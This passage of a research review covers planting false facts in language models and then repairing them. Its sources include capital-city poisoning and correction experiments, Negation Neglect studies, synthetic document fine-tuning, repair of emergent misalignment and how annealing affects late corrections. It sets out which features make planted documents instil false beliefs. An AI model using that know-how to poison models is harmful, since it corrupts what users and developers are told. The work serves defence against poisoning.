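| Game accuracy before correction | 81.1–93.5% | 88.8% |
| Game accuracy after correction | 10.8% | 82.7% |
| Boards won by the false capital after correction | 25 of 825 | 31 of 825 |
| Boards won by an unrelated city after correction | 711 of 825 | 112 of 825 |

The direct answers recovered early, with the models preferring the true capital in all 165 comparisons after 512 updates of correction and in 163 after 2,048. Most decisions also remained correct. The drop from 88.8 to 82.7% can't count as a lasting effect of the falsehood, because the clean models were unstable in this version. Three of the six clean continuations ended below 80% in the game and a fourth at exactly 80%. The contrast ranged from −3.6 to +30.9 points, so in at least one run correction did better relative to background training in the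 poisoned model than in the clean one.

The corrected poisoned models and the corrected clean models would both score 98.8% on a quiz, but their margins differed. The median margin per token was 4.5 to 5.1 in the poisoned models and 12.9 to 16.8 in the clean models. The poisoned models therefore favored the true capital by a factor of roughly 90 to 170, and the clean models by a factor of at least 400,000.

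The false capital also remained easier to elicit. When the prompt told the models to use it, the corrected poisoned models picked it on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the corrected clean models. Without that instruction, the false capital accounted for 31 of the poisoned models' 143 errors, compared with about 20 if the errors had been spread evenly across the seven wrong cities. The falsehood may therefore still have caused a few wrong decisions, even though the models did far better overall than in the version of the game where false statements replaced true ones.

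In a small pilot, the researchers put the true fact in the prompt of one of these corrected models. The model won 55 of 55 boards, compared with 43 without the added fact and 44 with an irrelevant one. Evidently, it could still play the game, and most of its errors came from failing to apply the fact it had stored. The same test would help explain why other models had fallen to chance. If they won with the fact in the prompt, that would suggest they could no longer access it during the game. If they still lost, that would suggest they could no longer answer this kind of question.

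The true statements kept in the data may have protected the second group of models, but the two versions also differed in how the researchers assigned the false capitals, what the background text contained and how precisely they computed the scores. Tian and Rizoiu don't credit the true statements alone and plan to vary these conditions one at a time. If the true statements matter, a falsehood about a well-known fact should be safer to correct than one about an obscure subject, because web text usually also contains the well-known truth.

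Background training without corrections did not repair the poisoned models of the second version. After 2,048 updates on text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers beginning with the false capital had risen from 121 to 146 of 165, with increases in all three runs. By then, the models gave the true capital a higher score than the false one in only 14 of 165 comparisons.

This result may not apply to ordinary pretraining, because the background text consisted of only 120 short geography statements, each repeated hundreds of times over 2.1 million tokens of training. That repetition could have made the models more likely to begin an answer with a city name, and the city they had most recently learned for these countries was the false one. An earlier single run with the same model gave a less extreme result. After background training four times as long as the poisoning,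 13 of 24 direct answers were still false, as were 12 of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B, another small open model.

### Larger models

Tian and Rizoiu also corrected Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, which have 8 and 9 billion weights and had already gone through post-training. They first trained the models on 12 false capitals for 512,000 tokens. They then trained copies on either corrective data or fresh background text for 128,000 tokens. Last, they trained every copy for another 512,000 tokens on text that didn't mention the affected capitals.

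When the researchers asked for a sentence about each of the 12 capitals, the Llama model that had received fresh background text still stated the false capital in 11 cases, and the Gemma model did so in all 12. The corrected models wrote true sentences in all 12 cases. After the final 512,000 tokens, neither corrected model stated any of the false capitals in response to 48 factual prompts. That final stage was as long as the original poisoning, so the correction was not just momentary, although this rests on one run per model.

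These runs can't show whether decisions recovered. Instead of using the guessing game, the researchers asked the models to write A or B for whichever of two groups of cities contained a country's capital. The corrected Llama gave no valid answer to any of the 768 prompts. Of 192 prompts, the corrected Gemma answered 119 correctly and chose A on 169. Models that had only ever trained on true capitals failed in the same way, so the falsehood did not cause the failures.

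The training recipe probably caused the failure. The background text for both models came from 80 documents, repeated many times. After training on true capitals and this text, Llama answered every decision prompt by reproducing one of the background passages. Its loss on new text rose while its loss on the training text was low, a typical sign of overfitting.

In a further experiment with Gemma, the researchers tried to protect this skill by mixing practice on made-up decision tasks into the correction. They counted a case as fully repaired only if the model answered every factual prompt about a country correctly and made the right decision for every ordering and labeling of the options. With correction alone, the model answered all 48 factual prompts correctly, but only 7 of 24 cases were fully repaired. With the practice tasks added, it answered 47 of the 48 prompts correctly, and 3 of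 the 24 cases were fully repaired. The truthfully trained model they started from was already poor at such decisions, getting 32 of 96 right, compared with 94 of 96 before any training on capitals.

Llama was tested on the guessing game in a separate experiment, where false capitals replaced true ones as in the main experiment with Qwen. Correction restored its direct answers, but all three corrected clean models fell below 80% in the game. The final contrast was positive for Llama, the opposite of the Qwen result. The collapse in game performance after correction has therefore been shown only in one small model, with 33 capitals and three training runs.

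### Evidence from other groups

No other published experiment appears to plant individual false facts in a language model, train it on the truth and then test how it uses those facts. Nearly everything known about how correction affects a model's decisions therefore comes from one preprint. The evidence that direct answers recover is stronger, because Tian and Rizoiu observed this in four model families, but it also lacks a close independent replication.

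In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) also successfully planted falsehoods, by training Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion weights on mixtures of true and false statements about 52 facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer in 5 to 9% of cases. This rose to between 27 and 33% when half were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. True statements can therefore limit how often a model repeats a falsehood if it is trained on both during the same stage, but this doesn't show that they can repair the model later.

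Churina and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect without retraining. They copied a clean model's activations at one layer into the poisoned model as it processed the same question. This restored the preference for the truth in up to 56.8% of cases, which shows that the rest of the poisoned network could often still produce the right answer. However, the method needs a clean model to copy from.

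The closest independent test of correction concerns bad advice rather than single facts. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on an equal mixture of harmful medical advice and harmless chat. This caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful material also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. A judge model rated 28.5% of its coherent answers to a standard set of questions as misaligned. Epifano then trained it for 107 more updates on one of three kinds of data, with three runs for each:

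| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| General chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Correct answers to the poisoned questions | 2.4% | about 75 |

The original model scored 85.5 for medical quality, so the corrections restored most of the lost quality but not all of it. As in the capital-city experiments, corrective data repaired far more of the damage than unrelated text did. But the unrelated text here, general chat, removed almost half of the misaligned answers, whereas the background training in those experiments left most of the false capitals in place.

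Correct answers to other medical questions reduced misalignment as much as correcting the poisoned answers did. This suggests that Epifano was mostly repairing a general tendency to give bad advice. Teaching a model other capitals is unlikely to correct a false one in the same way, since the capital of Peru gives no information about the capital of France.

A general tendency may also be easier to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that 200 harmless training examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that GPT-4o had acquired from insecure code. But when Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair in *An Emergent Mirage*, much of the apparently rapid repair disappeared once they controlled for response length. Some earlier repairs may therefore have depended on superficial features of the new data.

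Length is a less likely explanation for Epifano's result, because he chose general chat replies of about the same length as the corrections. He did not test whether the repair survives further training, and he leaves open whether the bad advice is gone or only suppressed.

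## Does it matter how the falsehood and the correction are written?

The corrections in the capital-city experiments stated the truth plainly and never mentioned the false capital, but most real corrections repeat the falsehood. A fact-check usually quotes the false claim before denying it, and a retraction notice appears above the full text of the withdrawn paper, so a model trained on either document is trained on the falsehood again.

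### Corrections that repeat the claim

Slocum and colleagues put a disclaimer at the top of every false training document, saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The disclaimer weakened the model's belief only in the most absurd claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. It made little or no difference for more plausible claims, even when a longer version identified which parts were false. When asked about the documents, the model easily classified them as untrustworthy.

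In 2026, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues took this much further in a study of what they call Negation Neglect. They invented six claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level Python textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that presented it as true, then surrounded each document with several sentences warning that the story was fabricated. In a stronger version, they also put a denial immediately before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim.

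They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model with 397 billion weights, on the documents for each claim. They then asked 50 questions per claim, of four types, and counted how often the answers treated the claim as true:

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| No documents about the claim | 2.5% |
| Training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
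| Documents with warnings in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered belief in the claims by less than four points, and repeating them around every sentence left belief at a similar level. The same model mostly rejected the claims when it had the documents in its prompt, so it could evidently understand the warnings, but this ability had little effect on what it learned in training. The effect also appeared in a smaller Qwen model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

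The researchers tried four other labels, including calling the claim fiction and giving it a 3% probability of being true, but none did better. After training on these documents, the smaller Qwen model's belief rate rose from 12% to above 97% in every case.

Two changes did reduce belief in the false claims. When the annotations also gave the true version of events, for example that Noah Lyles won the race, belief fell to 39.9% and stayed highest for the more plausible claims. Putting the denial inside the sentence that stated the claim worked far better. The researchers wrote new documents describing two claims as myths, in sentences like "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", and belief was 0% for one claim and 7% for the other.

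The 7% belief came from the claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, was a dentist. The model denied this in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. Training on "is not a dentist" had taught the model to associate his name with the profession. When the researchers excluded the words about dentistry from the loss, belief fell to 1.6%.

### Why a denied claim can grow stronger

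Next-token training scores every token, including those inside a quotation. If a document contains a warning followed by "Ed Sheeran won the 100m gold", the loss falls when the model assigns a higher probability to each word of that sentence. If all the documents about Sheeran and the race carry warnings, the loss never penalises the model for raising that probability everywhere, though ideally the model would raise it only after a warning.

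A small calculation, which is not from the study, illustrates this. Suppose the log-odds of the false continuation are *a* in ordinary text and *a* + *g* after a warning, where *a* is a general association between Sheeran and the medal, and *g* applies only when there is a warning. At the start, *a* = −3 and *g* = 0, so the false continuation has a probability of about 5% in both settings. Every training document has a warning, so the loss depends only on *a* + *g*, and gradient descent with one learning rate changes both terms equally. Raising the sum from −3 to 5 therefore adds 4 to each term. The false continuation now has a probability of 99% after a warning, which fits the training data, but also 73% in ordinary text, where *a* has risen to 1.

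If the training data also included ordinary documents naming the real winner, training on them would lower *a* again and leave *g* to account for the warned documents. This may be why models usually treat Harry Potter as fiction, since pretraining includes both the novels and much text that plainly discusses them as novels.

A local denial changes which words the model learns. Training on "Ed Sheeran did not win" teaches the model to predict "did not" after the name, so learning the sentence is largely the same as learning the denial. The remaining "dentist" answers show that a model can still learn the sentence without learning the denial.

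My toy model would be a poor guide to one further experiment, however, so the explanation is incomplete.

The researchers mixed the warned documents with answers to 150 open-ended questions in which the model denied that Mount Vesuvius had erupted in 2015. The model learned to deny the claim, and its loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same drop as without the denials. The model could therefore deny the claim and still predict the documents well. But when the researchers removed the denials and continued training, belief in the claim quickly rose again. In the calculation above, *a* would have barely changed, because *a* + *g* was already high enough. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have a bias towards representing claims as true, but do not establish where it comes from.

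In all these experiments, the warned documents were the model's first training on the claim as news, and none of the experiments planted a falsehood first and then used denials to repair it. The balance between denial and quotation could be different in a repair, because training on a token raises its score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to it. The push is 0.95 when p is 5%, but only 0.05 when p is 95%. Quoting a well-learned falsehood would therefore strengthen it little at first, but as the correction started to work and p fell, each quotation would strengthen it more. Whether the denials would outweigh the quotations is untested.

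The study also provides little evidence about pretraining, where documents about one claim are spread among millions of others. In rough tests with retracted scientific papers, the researchers found cases where a model repeated a paper's conclusions but mentioned the retraction when asked about the paper itself. This looks like the same effect outside the controlled experiments, but the model may also have trained on copies from before the retraction.

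### What makes planted documents effective

Mayne and colleagues made their documents by adapting a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, which Slocum and colleagues studied in detail. The method starts with several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, including background and consequences. A language model lists types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, then writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

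To find out which qualities matter, the researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the description in places, supported the claim only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders for names. They then had Claude, Anthropic's model, revise the documents with a different aim each time. Making the documents match the description or state the claim more directly substantially increased belief in the claim. Making them more realistic had much less effect. The original Llama model rated many of the finished documents as highly synthetic but still learned from them.

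Slocum and colleagues also found that documents were about equally effective whether they cited well-known people and institutions, cited invented ones or included no affiliations. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them, down to a single set of paraphrases. More varied documents greatly improved performance on tasks that relied on the claim indirectly, but barely changed answers to direct questions. Documents also worked better than plain expository text of the same total length.

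How well a falsehood took hold also depended on the claim itself. The probability that the model gave to the false option before training, measured with multiple-choice questions, explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. The model's own ratings of the claims' plausibility were a weaker predictor.

### When the source does matter

In other experiments, models did favour some kinds of text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies of each, in different styles and with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. Each biography had five wordings. After fine-tuning LLaMA 2 7B on both versions, they checked which one the model assigned a higher probability.

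The model preferred the newspaper version to the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons, and to the social media version in 60.7%. It preferred correctly spelled text to misspelled text in 59.5%. These preferences are modest, since a model with no preference would score 50%. The model still preferred newspaper text when the test sentences resembled a novel, so the effect wasn't just a matter of matching the test's style. Pythia-6.9B, another open model, preferred newspapers to social media more strongly, in 77.3% of comparisons.

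Li and colleagues suspected that models favour styles whose content tends to agree with other text. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers, then added unattributed biographies that supported one group more often than the other. The model came to favour the better-supported group, even on people the added biographies didn't cover. It had almost no preference when the two groups had equal support.

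*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result with meaningless labels. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on statements of who each alias was, along with questions and answers about the aliases. One random tag marked statements that agreed with the answers, and another marked statements that didn't. They then trained the model on new statements with either tag, without questions, and it made slightly more use of those with the reliable tag.

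A label can therefore influence what a model learns if, earlier in training, the label predicted whether other text would agree with the labeled text. This could explain why the warnings about Ed Sheeran failed, if the models had seldom trained on documents in which such warnings were informative. But when Mayne and colleagues tried, on a small scale, to teach models to use the warnings, the results were mixed or negative.

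The findings on style may be compatible with those of Slocum and colleagues. Li and colleagues put two competing versions in the same training set, which can expose a slight preference. Slocum and colleagues changed names and affiliations in documents that all supported the same claim. Famous names may also be a weaker signal of reliability than the style of a whole text.

### What this suggests for corrective data

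None of these studies planted a falsehood and then varied the wording of the correction, so any advice about corrections has to be inferred from them. The clearest inference is that a corrective document should state the true answer directly and, if it has to mention the false one, deny it in the same sentence. A warning at the top of an otherwise unchanged article looks like the worst choice. Corrective documents should also agree with one another on details, and attributing them to famous experts seems to help little.

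Corrections probably need variety as well. Tian and Rizoiu's repetitive corrections restored direct answers but not game scores, which resembles the results Slocum and colleagues got from documents with little variety. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because the clean models still played well after the same corrections.

Word order could matter too. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the real name before the alias, the model did very poorly on questions that went from the alias to the name. Models often learn a fact in one direction without learning its reverse. A corrective set should therefore include both "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France", since a later task might start from either France or Paris.

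A correction may have an advantage over the planted documents because a true claim often fits what the model has already learned. Slocum and colleagues found that models more easily learned claims to which they already assigned a high probability.

### Scattered errors and errors that follow a rule

How a falsehood relates to other falsehoods may matter as much as its wording. According to one theory, training might favour the truth because it takes fewer bits to store. A text to which a model assigns probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts its training data better also compresses them better. Correct answers in mathematics follow from a few rules, whereas unrelated mistakes have to be memorised one by one.

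Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one dataset the errors were random. In another they followed a consistent false rule for each type of problem, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket, so that a(b + c) becomes ab + c. The first problem below is his, and the other two follow the same pattern:

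| Problem | Correct | Random error | False rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(2x + 5) − 4x | 2x + 15 | 2x + 11 | 2x + 5 |
| 2(3x + 4) − x | 5x + 8 | 5x + 13 | 5x + 4 |
| 4(x + 3) + 2x | 6x + 12 | 6x + 7 | 6x + 3 |

A model that has learned the false rule can predict every answer in the last column, but nothing in the problems would let it predict 11, 13 and 7.

Measuring a preference for the truth is harder than it looks. Suppose a model has no preference and gives half its probability to the correct answer. If it can't tell which of 12 possible errors will appear, it divides the other half among them, about 4% each. Compared with any single error, the correct answer now seems to win by 12 to 1. To avoid this, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the errors that his program could have generated:

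share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)]

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its data scores 50%. The results were:

| Model size (weights) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, false rule | False rule, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
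| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Only the largest model favoured the correct answer, and only when the errors were random. The low shares in the smaller models don't show that they favoured the false answers, because small models also assign probability to strings that never occurred in training. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million weights gave the correct answer a probability of only 64.1%, even after training without any errors. With the false rule, the share fell slightly below 50%, mostly because the wrong answers were shorter.

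In a second dataset, where each problem had either a correct or an incorrect solution, models with at least 12 million weights favored correct solutions over random errors, and the correct share reached 59.4% at 86 million weights. In runs with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct share was between 54.5 and 56.8% with random errors and within one percentage point of 50% with a false rule. In these experiments, correct solutions therefore had a small advantage over random errors, and it didn't grow with model size.

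The evidence for compression as the explanation is weaker. If compression were responsible, a false rule that required more memory should lose more probability to the truth. Krestnikov tested false rules that required storing up to 64 constants, and the correct share didn't rise. He now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments and no longer claims it as the mechanism. Whether the model can predict the error seems to matter more. When a visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared, the correct share fell to between 43 and 45% in the larger models. The correct answer still beat that error, though, and the low share may partly reflect uncertainty about the arithmetic. In an exception to the main finding, one simple false rule, which altered only the first multiplication, lost to the truth by 55.6 to 44.4% at 86 million weights.

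Frequency had a large effect on errors that followed a rule. The model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions used the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. Being true gave the correct answer no visible advantage. It also gave none in Wikipedia paragraphs where Krestnikov replaced names consistently, for example changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models preferred the true paragraph slightly less than half the time.

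All these models were trained on true and false text mixed together, so the experiments don't show what happens when the true text comes later. But they suggest that a model won't necessarily favor corrective data just because it is true, especially when the falsehood is consistent. Tian and Rizoiu's models had learned one false capital for each country, repeated without contradiction, which is closer to the false rule than to scattered mistakes.

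## How much correct data is needed, and does a final stage of curated data supply it?

A well-written correction can still fail if it appears too rarely, or if it arrives when training has almost stopped changing the weights. No study seems to have counted how many correct documents it takes to overwrite a falsehood from pretraining. Researchers have instead measured how many updates it takes to change a single answer when every update trains on the new answer.

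### The cost of changing one fact

In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. For the smallest model, they made up 25,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. Each person appeared in 1,000 records covering 2000 to 2024. Birthdays stayed the same, while a typical person changed employer ten times.

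After pretraining, the researchers changed one fact at a time. If a model gave Google as a man's employer, they trained it repeatedly on one sentence naming PepsiCo, computing the loss only on the new employer's name. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They stopped training as soon as the model assigned PepsiCo a higher probability than Google.

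Their "step law" predicts how many updates this takes:

N ≈ D / (η × A × ‖g₀‖₁)

- N is the number of updates.
- D is the initial gap, ln p(old answer) − ln p(new answer). If the new answer is true and the old one false, D is the margin with its sign reversed.
- η is the learning rate.
- g₀ is the gradient before the first update. It lists how strongly the log-probability of the new answer responds to each trainable weight. ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of these numbers, ignoring their signs.
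- A is a constant, fitted to data, that allows for the speed changing as training goes on.

Adam, the optimiser they used, begins by moving every trainable weight by about η in whichever direction raises the log-probability of the new answer. A weight with a gradient of 0.02 therefore raises it by about 0.02η, and all the weights together raise it by η‖g₀‖₁. Dividing the gap by this speed, corrected by A, gives the number of updates needed.

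D is the logarithm of a ratio, so the number of updates needed for a correction rises slowly as the model becomes more confident in the old answer. Suppose a model gives a falsehood a probability of 0.9 and the truth 0.0001. D is then ln 9,000, or about 9.1. If the truth were ten times less likely, D would grow by only 2.3, so the correction would take about 25% more updates if each update reduced D by the same amount as before.

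Zhao and Zhu compared models trained on each person's records in chronological order with models trained on the same records in random order. At 110 million weights, the chronological model had a gap 1.27 times as large as the shuffled model's and a gradient sum 2.82 times as large. The law predicts that the chronological model needs 1.27/2.82 = 0.45 times as many updates. It needed 51 updates and the shuffled model needed 88, a ratio of 0.58.

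Much of the error comes from treating A as the same for both models. On facts that change over time, the average speed during an update was 1.3 times the initial speed in the chronological model and 1.8 times in the shuffled one. Including this difference changes the prediction to 0.45 × 1.8/1.3 = 0.62, much closer to 0.58. Across all 18 combinations of model size and training data, predicted and observed counts had a correlation of 0.91.

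In this study, a fact counts as "overwritten" as soon as the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, when the margin is barely above zero. On a smaller sample of facts, the researchers also measured how long it took to reach a margin of 3, where the new answer is about 20 times as likely as the old one. This took 63.5 updates in the chronological model and 108 in the shuffled one. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models had even larger margins. These update counts also come from a fixed prompt for each fact, so they don't cover reworded questions or downstream use.

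In every comparison, replacing an old answer took more updates than teaching a fact about a new person. In shuffled models without dates, it took about 1.5 times as many updates at 110 million weights (88 versus 59) and 1.9 times as many at 682 million (118 versus 63.5). Zhao and Zhu attribute the increase in this ratio to larger models being more confident in what they learned. It is unknown whether the ratio keeps growing in models a thousand times larger.

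The learning rate matters almost as much as the law predicts. When the researchers cut it tenfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, the shuffled model needed 781 updates instead of 92.5. A correction therefore takes a roughly fixed total learning rate, summed over the updates that contain it. But that total depends on the training method. With all the original weights trainable, the same model needed only 24 updates at the lower rate.

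A developer can't use the law to calculate how many correct documents to add, because each update in these tests used only the correction. In pretraining, an update that includes a correction also includes thousands of other documents, and most of them move the weights in unrelated directions.

### Why the order of the data matters

The chronological models also show that later text can displace facts learned from earlier text. At any point in training, they did well on questions about the years they had just trained on and badly on questions about other years, even when the question named the year. The earlier facts were outdated rather than false, though, and the study didn't test whether the models still stored them.

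The reason is that the year helps predict the next record much more after shuffling. In the chronological data, 99% of a person's consecutive records agreed on each fact, so a model could predict well while mostly ignoring the year. Using the year would have reduced its uncertainty by at most 0.01 bits per record. After shuffling, records from 2005 and 2020 could appear side by side, and using the year reduced uncertainty by 0.69 bits. The models trained on shuffled data therefore learned to keep several answers and choose between them by date.

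Chronological models also closed the gap to a new answer about 2.5 times as fast on average. Their gradients were larger, especially in the middle layers. The experiments do not show why chronological training has this effect.

Zhao and Zhu ran the most useful experiment on a late corrective stage. They started with a 110-million-weight model pretrained on shuffled records, only half of which had dates. When a question gave no year, the model produced the latest value 25% of the time. They then trained two copies of it for about 2,800 more updates on a selection of the same records, at pretraining's final learning rate. One copy received each person's recent records in order, and the other received the same records shuffled. Afterward, the first copy gave the latest value 93% of the time, and the second 22%.

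Each person had 200 undated records in this stage, covering every change of value. With ten changes of employer, that is about 18 records per employer. One of a person's records appeared about every 14 updates, in a batch of 2,560, so the final employer was the most recent one for only about 250 updates. A few dozen mentions at most were evidently enough for many facts, even though each was a tiny part of its batch.

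That result is encouraging for late corrections, but it doesn't establish how much correct data is needed in general. The model had already trained on all of these records, so the stage may have brought out answers it had stored rather than taught it new ones. Its training text also consisted entirely of short, similar biographies, while a correction in a web corpus competes with text of every kind.

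The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemma-2-9B-it and 5,324 real facts that had changed, such as the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur. The stage contained 140 million tokens. Of these, 87 million were about the changed facts, or about 16,000 per fact including text about earlier years, and the rest were ordinary web text. With the recent answers in chronological order, accuracy on the latest answer rose from 42% to 98%. Less data might have worked too, but the study doesn't report testing smaller amounts.

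In the Gemma experiment, the extra training also harmed the model's recall of facts that were left out of it. The model lost about 25% of the past-year answers it had previously got right on omitted facts that change over time and came from the same collection, but its accuracy on a separate set of facts barely changed.

This suggests that corrections to falsehoods work best when they come after the last copy of the false claim. If the true and false versions are mixed throughout training, training rewards learning both. Krestnikov's models learned both the true rule and a consistent false one.

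### Earlier evidence that late corrections are difficult

Two older studies suggest that a late correction may have to overcome a small gradient and a model that has become worse at learning.

In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a Google model with 737 million weights, on successive versions of Wikipedia. Passages that updated an old fact produced considerably smaller gradients than passages with entirely new information, and many of the gradients for updated facts were close to zero. They suspect that an updated passage looks so much like the old one that the model processes it as familiar text.

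By the step law, a smaller gradient means more updates. However, these gradients covered all the names and dates the model had to fill in, and many of those in an updated passage may not have changed. The total could therefore be small even if the gradient for the one changed fact was large. Zhao and Zhu avoided this problem by counting only the new answer in the loss.

T5-large also did not prefer the updated facts. After training on the articles that changed in March 2023, with all its weights trainable, it gave the outdated answer to 2.43% of questions and the updated one to 2.23%. These low scores mainly reflect how poorly the model answered questions without a source to consult. But when the researchers offered only the two answers as options, the models chose the outdated one more than half the time.

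The second study looks at when the correction arrives. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, examined checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They treated part of each layer as a memory made up of many vectors, and measured how strongly the model used each vector on average. They then converted these averages into shares pᵢ that add up to 1 and computed

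H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Knowledge entropy, the paper's term for the sum of H over the layers, is high when a model draws on many memory vectors and low when it relies mostly on a few. It fell steadily during pretraining.

The researchers then trained each checkpoint further on biomedical abstracts, inserting passages about invented things ten times each. Late checkpoints learned the invented material less well than early ones did and lost more of their existing abilities. This may be because new information keeps changing the same few active vectors. To test this, the researchers amplified the less active half of the vectors in the final checkpoint. That checkpoint then learned more and forgot less, but it still did worse than one from the middle of pretraining.

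This result applies to learning in general, so a late falsehood should be as hard to learn as a late truth. The study measured learning in a separate stage after pretraining, with the same learning rate for every checkpoint. In a real run, the learning rate usually falls as well, so the timing of a correction matters even more.

### How much each batch counts in the final model

Developers often save their best data for annealing, hoping the model will best retain what it learned last. But the falling learning rate makes each update smaller, so the last data can have very little effect.

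Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured this trade-off in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. They computed a finished model's loss on every batch it was trained on, then plotted the loss against the batch's position in training to get a re-evaluation curve. Where the curve is low, the final model predicts the training text unusually well, which suggests that it retained more from that point in training. They produced 600 curves for models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights.

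Two settings do most to determine the curve. The first is the learning rate, and the second is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. If λ is the strength of the weight decay, the contribution of update i to the final weights is

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

The first factor is larger when the learning rate is high at update i. The others give the fraction of the contribution that remains after each later update shrinks it, up to the last update, T. Early updates can be large, but most of their effect disappears by the end of training. Nearly all of the effect of the final updates remains, but those updates are small.

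Consider a run where the learning rate falls in a straight line from its peak to zero. Assume that the peak rate, multiplied by λ and by the number of updates, equals 10, which is close to the setting of one of Bergsma and colleagues' models. Leaving out the brief warm-up at the start, the formula gives:

| Position in training | Learning rate, share of peak | Fraction that survives later decay | Weight in the final model, relative to the maximum |
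|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0.7% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% | 75% |
| 68% | 32% | 61% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | almost 100% | 5% |

By this calculation, a correction in the last hundredth of training counts for about as little as one at the start. The formula flatters early data, however. The weight changes that suit an early batch may no longer suit it once the rest of the network has changed. Bergsma and colleagues therefore predict the shape of the curve as

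1 − √c(t) × tᵐ

where t is the fraction of training completed, c(t) is the scaled contribution at that point, and m is a fitted exponent that reduces the effect of early batches. The predicted and measured shapes had a correlation of about 0.98.

To test whether the curve helps decide when to place data in training, they trained ten copies of a 610-million-weight model on 50 billion tokens. Each copy received the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of training. Under all three learning-rate schedules they tried, the copy that predicted new code best had received this text where the curve was lowest.

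With one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training. The loss on new text then fell quickly, but the best place for the code was before the drop. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning (2026)* offers an intuitive explanation for such sudden improvements. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce around while making progress, and lowering the rate lets them settle, which reveals the progress already made. A falling loss during annealing is therefore weak evidence that the model is learning the curated facts.

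A low point on the curve would favour a false statement in that part of training as much as a true one. If a curated collection repeats a common myth, placing it there would strengthen the myth.

### Three updates at the end of Llama 3

A final stage can be very short, as it was for Llama 3 405B. The model's learning rate fell from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to zero over the last 40 million tokens. Bergsma and colleagues point out that this is only about three updates, since each batch held 16 million tokens. Together, these updates could move a weight only 1 to 2% as far as a single update at the peak learning rate.

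Meta tested annealing on practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights improved considerably, but the version with 405 billion hardly changed. Meta explained that the larger model already reasoned well enough without such examples. Bergsma and colleagues argue that it could not have learned much from three tiny updates anyway.

Both explanations may be right. The second assumes that the test used the same short schedule as the final model. To judge other datasets, Meta annealed a half-trained 8-billion-weight model on 40 billion tokens, a thousand times as many as in the final stage of the 405B model. The failure of the short stage means that a developer can add a curated final stage with too few updates to correct anything, but it isn't evidence against annealing in general.

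### Annealing stages in 2025 and 2026

Other recent final stages have been much longer. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, and four technical reports give further details. *WSM* (2025) describes a preliminary test on Ling-lite, which had already trained on 7 trillion tokens. *MiniLingua* (2025) introduces a small model for European languages. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) extends the training of two versions of a model, and *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares schedules with and without extra curated data.

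| Report | Length of final stage | Data | Final learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
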